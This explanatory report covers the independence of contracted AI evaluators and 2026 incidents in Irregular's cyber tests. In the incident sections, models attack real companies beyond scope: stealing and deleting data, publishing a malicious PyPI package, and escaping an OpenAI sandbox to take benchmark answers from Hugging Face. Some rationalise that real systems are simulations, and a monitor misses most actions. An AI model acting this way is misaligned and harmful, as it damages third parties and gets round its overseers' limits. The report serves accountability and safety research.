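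The calculation also assumes that someone will notice each failure. Failures are hard to spot in a hacking test because the model is supposed to attack things, and most monitoring tools flag its permitted actions too. Irregular's incidents also tended to occur late in a run, often after hundreds of steps. If reviewers caught only half of such failures, the chance of finding none in 3,000 runs would again be 86%.

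The hardest assumption to satisfy is that test conditions match real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, which UK AISI tested with internet access and no cyber safeguards, acted outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Irregular's rate was at least 2,000 times lower, but it came from different models and scenarios and covered a narrower kind of failure. Neither figure predicts how often a model would act out of scope in ordinary use. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

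### Conditions that limit a positive result

Test conditions also matter when a model succeeds. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest practice network so far. It designed the network to resemble a well-secured company's and did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

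This is strong evidence about what the models can do under those conditions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of winning 12 times in a row. Sol's failures are weaker evidence that it can't succeed, because even 12 straight failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22%.

Three conditions limit what the results show about real companies. UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and says the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as they are in the public versions. The results are still relevant to an attacker who finds a way around the safeguards. No security team was watching the network, as in the institute's earlier ranges. Finally, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error let the model start with more access than the designers had intended,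 so its 12 wins do not measure how often it would succeed from the planned starting point.

All three conditions made the attack easier, so the results probably overstate what a member of the public could do to a defended company with the released model. The results still matter, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

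### Conclusions that depend on withheld information

An evaluator who reviews only documents can see only what the developer includes in them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developer did not intend, was unlikely. The public read a redacted version, while METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's internal version and published its findings in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based solely on that internal document. The reviewers could examine Anthropic's reasoning but not the tests and records behind it.

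They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected.

Some examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would probably have judged the monitoring too favourably. METR's reviewers could correct for what the public version left out, but not for anything missing from the internal version.

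METR had much more information in November, when it reviewed a different part of the same report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the extra access.

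Evaluators can at least tell readers where their evidence is incomplete. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the company's redactions and tried to indicate which of its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. But Anthropic could veto publication of the October review. METR says the company made no redactions and no conclusions changed during publication.

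### What an evaluator can answer for

An evaluator can answer only for what it could examine: one version of a model, under certain conditions, for a certain number of runs, with the documents it received. If the developer changes the model after the test, the evaluator's findings may no longer apply. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly in the last 20 business days before release. The developer remains responsible for such changes, and for any evidence it withheld, since only the developer knows about them.

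An evaluator with deeper access can vouch for more, but only if it has enough staff to use that access and can rely on keeping it. Anthropic has promised employee-like access to embedded evaluators such as METR, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, a separate issue from how much it can see.

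Even an evaluator with generous access may not know that something is missing. Anthropic's July scan of its cyber evaluations found three break-ins but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If it had sent METR only the transcripts from its first scan, METR could have studied them all without learning of the fourth break-in.

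## Can an evaluator be independent if the developer chooses and pays it?

Even an evaluator with full access to a model and its records may report on them misleadingly if it stands to gain. A contracted evaluator, for example, could gain more work from the same developer. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remained about the field's independence.

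The case against the independence of contracted evaluators has five steps:

1. The developer chooses the evaluator, so it can pick a lenient one.
2. The developer pays the evaluator, or supplies the model access and computing that the tests need.
3. The developer has a say in the scope, so it can keep weak spots out of the test.
4. The developer can approve or block what the evaluator publishes.
5. The developer decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

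An evaluator chosen and paid by the developer risks losing income and access if it publishes harsh findings. It can protect both without lying, by choosing the milder of two defensible wordings or leaving out a doubtful result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that this bias towards the client can be unconscious.

### The terms evaluators work under

Little is public about how developers choose their evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessment as something for member companies to use "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to them. Brundage and colleagues write that developers take part voluntarily, under individually negotiated contracts, and sometimes do not disclose who the evaluators were. This secrecy would allow a developer to shop for a lenient evaluator, but it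 does not show that any has done so.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results. SecureBio asks for funding to cover its costs in some engagements and accepts none in others, and it discloses which applies in every public report. As of 2025, METR took no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits.

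A ban on paying for particular results removes the most obvious incentive to favor the developer, but an evaluator may still believe that its next contract depends on pleasing the developer. Refusing money does not fully solve the problem, because the evaluator still needs the developer to give it access to the model.

Evaluators have more control over the scope of an evaluation. SecureBio chooses its own methods, asks for versions of the model without safety filters, and says in its report if its access was inadequate. The scope can matter more than the evaluator's independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology points to a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

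Developers' control is clearest over publication. In November 2025 OpenAI released excerpts from its agreements with pre-deployment testers. Testers may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI reviews it and approves it in writing. One excerpt exempts results obtained on publicly released versions of the model, but not on unreleased versions, which would include the helpful-only models used in many capability evaluations. An evaluator who found a dangerous ability in one of these would need OpenAI's approval to publish, at least until the two-year confidentiality period ended. Trade secrets stay confidential for longer.

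OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. SecureBio, which has tested OpenAI models before release, describes a narrower role for developers, who see its reports in advance and can ask it to redact confidential business information but have no authority to remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio may have negotiated different terms from those in the excerpts, or OpenAI may have a right of approval that it does not use to remove such findings. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the excerpts also require the terms of the agreement to be kept confidential.

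The fear of losing future access is harder to document. Brundage and colleagues describe it as an implicit pressure that evaluators may face, and add that the prospect of bad press is a further reason for them to soften their conclusions. The pressure depends on how much an evaluator needs its clients, so a company that relies on testing contracts for its income has less freedom to resist it. By contrast, a member of Redwood Research, commenting on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to the organisation.

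Some evaluators publish criticism of developers they depend on. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report came out in October 2026 even though Anthropic had the right to veto it. But readers can learn little from published criticism about what other evaluators held back. They often can't adjust for bias themselves either, because most evaluation reports omit the evaluators' conflicts of interest and level of access, as *Audit Cards* (2025) found.

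### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether such arrangements distort results comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required each highly polluting plant to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant hired and paid.

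The scheme had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

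The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them (233) for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
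- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the legal limit. For particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%.

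About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the terms of the work rather than from better auditors joining the new system. The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

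### What carries over to AI testing

AI evaluators also depend on the companies they assess, so the same evaluator would probably report differently under different terms, as audit firms did in Gujarat. The size of the effect would probably differ, because many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have made up readings and there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. AI evaluators would more likely make errors of emphasis or omission, which are harder to count.

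Repeat checks would be easier for AI in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a tested model and a second evaluator can rerun the same tests on it. Pollution changes from day to day, and in Gujarat the typical repeat visit came ten days after the audit. But the Gujarat checks also relied on standard instruments and a legal limit, and AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of either. If two teams disagreed about a model, it would often be unclear which was right. A bonus for agreeing with the second team might also discourage an evaluator from trying an unusual method that could reveal a new danger.

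Random assignment needs plenty of auditors who can do one another's work. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. They estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, while UK AISI reported more than 100 technical staff. These organisations also specialise (Apollo looks mainly for deception), so a lottery to choose the evaluator for a test might have only one or two entrants.

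In a small market, developers have few other evaluators to choose from, which gives a respected evaluator some bargaining power. An evaluator known to everyone in the field also has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to do good work, but they say recent American history suggests that reporting does not stay reliable without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets. They cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

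The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that acted on what it learned. Gujarat's regulator issued a closure notice or had the plant's electricity cut off more than 70% of the time when its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit. AI developers rarely face anything similar, since policymakers took binding action on only one of the adverse findings in the Belfer Center's study. More honest AI evaluations would give the public better information but might not make models safer unless someone could act on the results.

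### Proposed remedies and the objections to them

The Center for Democracy and Technology describes proposals made in 2026 that range from audits of particular uses of AI to a government body that would approve systems before release. Several would change who selects the evaluator.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends that institutions with a record of serving the public interest run the evaluations. It suggests combining the national security expertise of RAND, a research organisation, with the civil rights expertise of non-profits such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. If such a body assigned the evaluators, developers could no longer pick lenient ones or drop critical ones.

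The main objection is capacity. The Council concedes that no institution has yet done this work at scale. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* says the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, cannot assess models systematically on its $15 million budget. A public body may also serve its government's interests. Brundage and colleagues would guard against this by letting several governments appoint and remove the board of any body that oversees AI auditors.

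With pooled funding, a developer would not pay its evaluator directly. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that many assessors are small enough to easily become dependent on the companies they test. Anthropic also supports pooled funding, along with safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The money could come from an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or insurers. Brundage and colleagues discuss these options but don't recommend any of them, because there is little evidence about which would work.

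Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments, but they are better able to price the everyday risks of using AI than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. Pooled funding still leaves developers to choose their evaluators. Duflo and colleagues argue that in Gujarat, plants would still have shopped for favourable auditors if a central fund had paid whichever auditor they chose.

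Publishing the conditions of each engagement would be easier to arrange. In December 2025 eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio, Transluce and RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which issued a standard called AEF-1. The standard forbids payment that depends on results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest such as financial dependence, and expects them to choose their own methods. It also covers disclosure of limits on access and publication, so that a reader can see, for example, whether a developer had the right to approve a report.

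However, AEF-1 is voluntary, and disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. An evaluator can refuse a contract that doesn't meet the standard, but the developer can then hire someone less demanding. Irregular was not among the forum's founding members, although a company can follow the standard without belonging to the forum.

Brundage and colleagues also propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify. They define four AI Assurance Levels:

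- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. They recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and covers risks across the whole company. It is their near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

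The grades would show readers how much an auditor's conclusion relies on the developer's word, but they would not change who chooses or pays the auditor. They could also make a weak science look more exact than it is. UK AISI considers the science too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce employ several of the paper's authors and could gain work if developers adopted such audits, though the proposal may still be sound.

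Accreditation would set minimum requirements for the auditors themselves. The same paper proposes qualifications at several levels and a body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. The model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. A June 2026 discussion draft in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section on independent verification.

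Auditors in Gujarat were already certified and could lose their certificates, yet false reports were common until someone began repeating the measurements. An accrediting body for AI would therefore need the staff and access to redo some evaluations. Panellists at Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* called the existing field "dramatically under-resourced".

Standard accounting rules would also be hard to apply in such a small market. Some professions consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. An AI evaluator whose income came equally from its clients would need at least seven clients to meet the 15% limit and ten to meet the 10% limit. Few developers work at the frontier, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher, or that evaluators could take on other kinds of clients.

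### Would more distant auditors test as well?

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that a few skilled firms close to the developers will test better than distant, fully independent auditors. METR's work on Anthropic's internal monitoring gives this some support, because it relied on access that a distant auditor would lack. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work and would have to start again after every reassignment. Duflo and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it is serious.

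Strict independence rules could also exclude much of the available talent, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. Recent employees of a developer could work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction.

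The reply is persuasive about finding flaws, which depends on skill and familiarity, but less so about reporting them. A skilled evaluator can find a serious problem and still describe it gently, and closeness to the client may make that more likely. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Yet their experiment made reports more accurate without replacing the audit firms, so changing the terms of auditors' work can help even where close relationships remain.

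For AI testing, this suggests keeping the skilled firms and changing their contracts. A developer could hire an evaluator for several releases at a time, so that the evaluator would not lose the next job over one harsh report. The developer could also give up the right to block unfavourable findings and keep only the right to remove secrets. Neither change requires a new law or more evaluators. Pooled funding and repeat tests by a second team would help further but would take longer to organise.

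The developer would still control access to its unreleased models, so the evaluator would remain partly dependent on it. Readers can allow for this by giving more weight to a contracted evaluator's criticism of its client than to its praise, because the evaluator had reasons to soften the criticism.

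## What happened when tests run by the firm Irregular reached real companies?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during cyber tests run by Irregular, a contracted evaluator. The models were supposed to attack only simulated companies, but they could reach the internet from the test environment. Anthropic has published far more about these events than the other companies, so most of the known detail comes from its account of its own models.

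### How the break-ins came to light

Anthropic found its cases after OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. Starting on 23 July, Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts of 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access.

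The search found six runs in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six attacked the same organisation and the other two each attacked a different one, so Anthropic counted three incidents at three organisations.

On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and the organisations, though at first it could reach only two of the organisations. Neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic says Irregular had not known about the open connection either. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about a similar break-in, and on 30 July Anthropic published its findings.

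### Why the models could reach the internet

Anthropic's prompt for each exercise described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines had access. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. If Claude ran out of options inside the environment, it could therefore keep searching outside it, with an instruction to attack and a false description of its surroundings.

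Anthropic had switched off the cyber classifiers, as is usual in a capability evaluation. But the models had been through the company's ordinary safety training, unlike helpful-only models, so the incidents are also some evidence of how well that training worked.

Anthropic attributes all the incidents to a misconfiguration, although the models reached the internet by different routes. Claude Opus 4.7 worked in a software container with a direct internet connection. During the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found login details that gave it access. An internal research model passed its traffic through the machines it was supposed to attack, which were online. Removing the direct connection would not necessarily have closed the other two routes.

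A second fault in one exercise was that its fictional target shared a name with a real domain. According to Irregular, the exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company steal data from a production database (one in live use). Irregular's engineers usually check that no real company or website uses a name they have invented, but they missed this domain, which was not widely known.

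The prompt gave the model both the company's name and the internal addresses of the simulated target. Most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful the model went to the real domain. Irregular says that domain lacked several common protections and was easy for most leading models to exploit.

### The company with the matching name

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs of this exercise. Its task was to find the name of a particular user of the fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the simulated target without finding the name. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real business with a nearly identical name, whose web application was on the public internet.

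The model counted 433 users of the application and downloaded their email addresses. It read their data, deleted a user account and collected chat histories before it lost access. Anthropic's July post had mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data, but not the deletion, which appeared in the September assessment. The company called this the most serious impact of the three incidents.

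Opus 4.7 also found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left behind. The accounts could have come from Anthropic's other runs or from another developer's model, because Irregular says several models targeted the domain.

In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued each time. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. To find out why, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the transcript and questioned it. The model said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission to access the system 75% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

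Anthropic also edited the transcript to see what would change Opus 4.7's behaviour. Adding a registration record for a business several years old made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the site in about 67% of continuations. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than altering or scanning. A direct note from the operator stopped it completely. Without a clear prohibition, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

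### The malicious Python package

The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Inside the exercise, the model found set-up instructions for a made-up company's software developers. The set-up required a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software, but no package of that name existed. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company's machines to install it. Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution but considers it plausible. The designers would have expected it to happen inside the simulation.

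Publishing on the real PyPI took most of the session. The model needed an account, which required an email address, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It failed to find a free number, then tried and failed to raise money for one, using credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package.

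PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked login details to Mythos 5, which used them to enter the company's live database. The model had no information about this company when it published the package. The session timed out while the model was preparing another package.

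Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet. Soon after settling on the plan, it wrote that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the certificate authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites' identities) and partly because the machines' clocks showed 2026. When the scanners began installing its package, it described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

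To test how far the evidence supported that conclusion, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the run without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of real systems. During the run itself, while pursuing the flag, the model had clearly recognised such signs in about 1% of its actions.

The model might have acted outside the sandbox even if it had recognised the evidence that the system was real. Anthropic added signs of this just before the model committed to its plan. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at roughly 45%. The model gave up uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of those continuations,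 it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

Anthropic also tried reminding the model which systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

### The scan of 9,000 targets

The third incident involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic considers about as capable as Mythos 5. The environment automatically shut down the model's assigned target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model then went looking for the machine and ended up on the public internet.

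It investigated at length whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its old target belonged to other competitors in the exercise. It tried to break into several of them and got into one, which belonged to a real company. There it read credentials from an exposed debugging page and used SQL injection, a well-known way of inserting commands into a database query. It downloaded files and planted a script to control the machine remotely.

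Late in the run, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack. No other model in the three incidents stopped for that reason. In July Anthropic said this was the newest of the three models and that the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It cautioned that three incidents were too few to be confident.

Later tests suggest that the model stopped its attack partly by luck. When Anthropic restarted it from the point where it had stopped, it broke off the attack within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in the others, but Anthropic does not know how likely that was. When Anthropic told the model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

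### The January incident

The fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, was the earliest. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to abort, but the command failed because of a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The model tried to give up seven more times.

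It then explored the environment and got out by the same route as the research model. On a third party's machine, it found a file containing a password that gave it administrator rights. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its text allowance. Unlike Mythos 5, it never described its surroundings as a simulation. It assumed that the machines belonged to the exercise, and only 1% of its reasoning raised the possibility that they might not.

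Anthropic did not name the evaluator when it disclosed this case, but the evaluator was almost certainly Irregular. Anthropic says the same partner built all four evaluations, and it had named Irregular as the partner in the first three.

Three of the four incidents began after the model had failed to complete its task by the intended means. Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions, the research model's target had shut down, and Opus 4.6 had broken its own target. In the fourth, Mythos 5 settled on the PyPI plan within its first 70 actions.

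### Anthropic's change of explanation

In July, Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying that the models had believed the internet was a simulation. This explanation relied heavily on the models' own writing, in which they had repeatedly called it one. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security, along with motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. On 9 September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

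The September assessment also discloses that Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Employees found the version without this training much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls leaving out the training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

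In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did better, but still took one roughly 30% of the time. These rates are hard to apply to the real internet because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the PyPI attack. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, catch this behaviour reliably.

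### What OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed

OpenAI reported on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a basic weakness in a real website during an Irregular exercise, then found and used credentials for operating the site. The exercise's fictional target shared its name with the site's domain. Like Claude, OpenAI's models had been told that they had no internet access. OpenAI said that Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but that its audit was continuing.

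Meta's case became public the same week. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the model Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed its internal systems. Maundrill (2026), in *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, reported that Meta confirmed a model had exploited a weakness in an outside service and said it had learned of this from Irregular. Meta promised a full retrospective. In a later statement, summarised in EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, Meta said that the model had accessed information and altered a website's database. Meta's security team had reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

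Gemini models broke into three companies' servers in May but reportedly took no information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). Google confirmed the incidents only after press reports in September. It was described in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) as one of the few AI labs that had not yet disclosed a security lapse.

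| Developer | Model | When it happened | When it became public | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | 9 September | A third party's systems |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and a research model | April or later | 30 July | Three organisations |
| OpenAI | Not named | Not stated | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | By 6 August | One company |
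| Google | Gemini | May | 18 September | Three companies |

Different rows may include the same organisations. OpenAI's model and Claude Opus 4.7 each attacked a site whose name matched the fictional target's, and Irregular has described only one such exercise. None of the companies has named the victims, so outsiders cannot count them.

### Where the accounts differ

Irregular says that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The accounts conflict partly because it is unclear what "issue" means. Irregular's post deals mainly with the matching company name, which explains the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases. The name had no part in the PyPI attack or the research model's scan, where the models needed only internet access. If the issue is the open internet access, then all the cases share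 it, but it wasn't confined to one scenario.

Google's disclosure also fits the single-scenario account poorly. Irregular mentions one real domain that models attacked and a second site, with a somewhat similar name, where one model found publicly posted credentials, but Gemini reached three companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular nevertheless told reporters the breaches involving all four developers were part of the same issue.

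The companies also use different words for the cause. Anthropic writes of a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, which implies that they had made different assumptions about the set-up. It also uses "misconfiguration", as does OpenAI, while Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular specifically. Irregular uses "human oversight" only for the failure to spot the real domain. In its August post, it says only that someone had unintentionally made internet access available.

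Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said more directly at a conference on 3 November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, and he mentioned time pressure, EconoTimes reports. Neither company has publicly explained how the misunderstanding arose. An explanation would help settle who should have checked the connection.

The reported dates are also confusing. Constantin places the incidents in May, which is right for Google but not for Meta's test in early July or Anthropic's in January. Lahav said Irregular fixed the problem the same day, presumably meaning the day it learned of the problem, since the known break-ins span about six months.

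Irregular also said that it had timed its August post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment until September. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that an Irregular spokesperson declined on 7 August to say whether any other clients were affected. Irregular later said that it had told the affected developers in late July. If that included Google, Irregular already knew that a fourth client was affected when it declined to answer.

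The sharpest disagreement is about the models. Irregular does not believe the matching-name incident reveals anything notable about any particular model's behaviour, because most leading models could have exploited such a weak site. Its spokesperson also said that the incidents had not involved "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin notes that this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the extensive lengths Mythos 5 went to.

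Irregular's point about capability is reasonable, since the weaknesses were basic. But it doesn't explain the models' behaviour, because a model that can break into a site may still decline to. Anthropic's September account is more credible on behaviour. It is based on experiments with the transcripts, and it shifts part of the blame from a supplier's environment to Anthropic's own models, which is against the company's interest.

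### METR's investigation

METR does not appear to have published findings on the Irregular incidents by early December 2026. If its work began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, the initial eight weeks ended in early November, but Anthropic said it intended to give METR as long as it needed. METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk report and of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident are separate.

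METR has yet to report, and so far nobody outside the companies has publicly confirmed the account of what the models did. Anthropic released a transcript of the PyPI run, so outsiders can check its reading of that incident. It withheld the other transcripts to protect the organisations affected.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The incident that prompted Anthropic's search differed from Irregular's in that no outside evaluator took part and the models had to break through a barrier. OpenAI had its production classifiers off while it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark it later used for Astra. The models had no direct internet access and could only install software packages through an intermediary program that OpenAI hosted on its own network.

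The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to get out of the sandbox. They then moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, broke into its servers with stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its production database. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, and OpenAI says its own security team had also noticed it.

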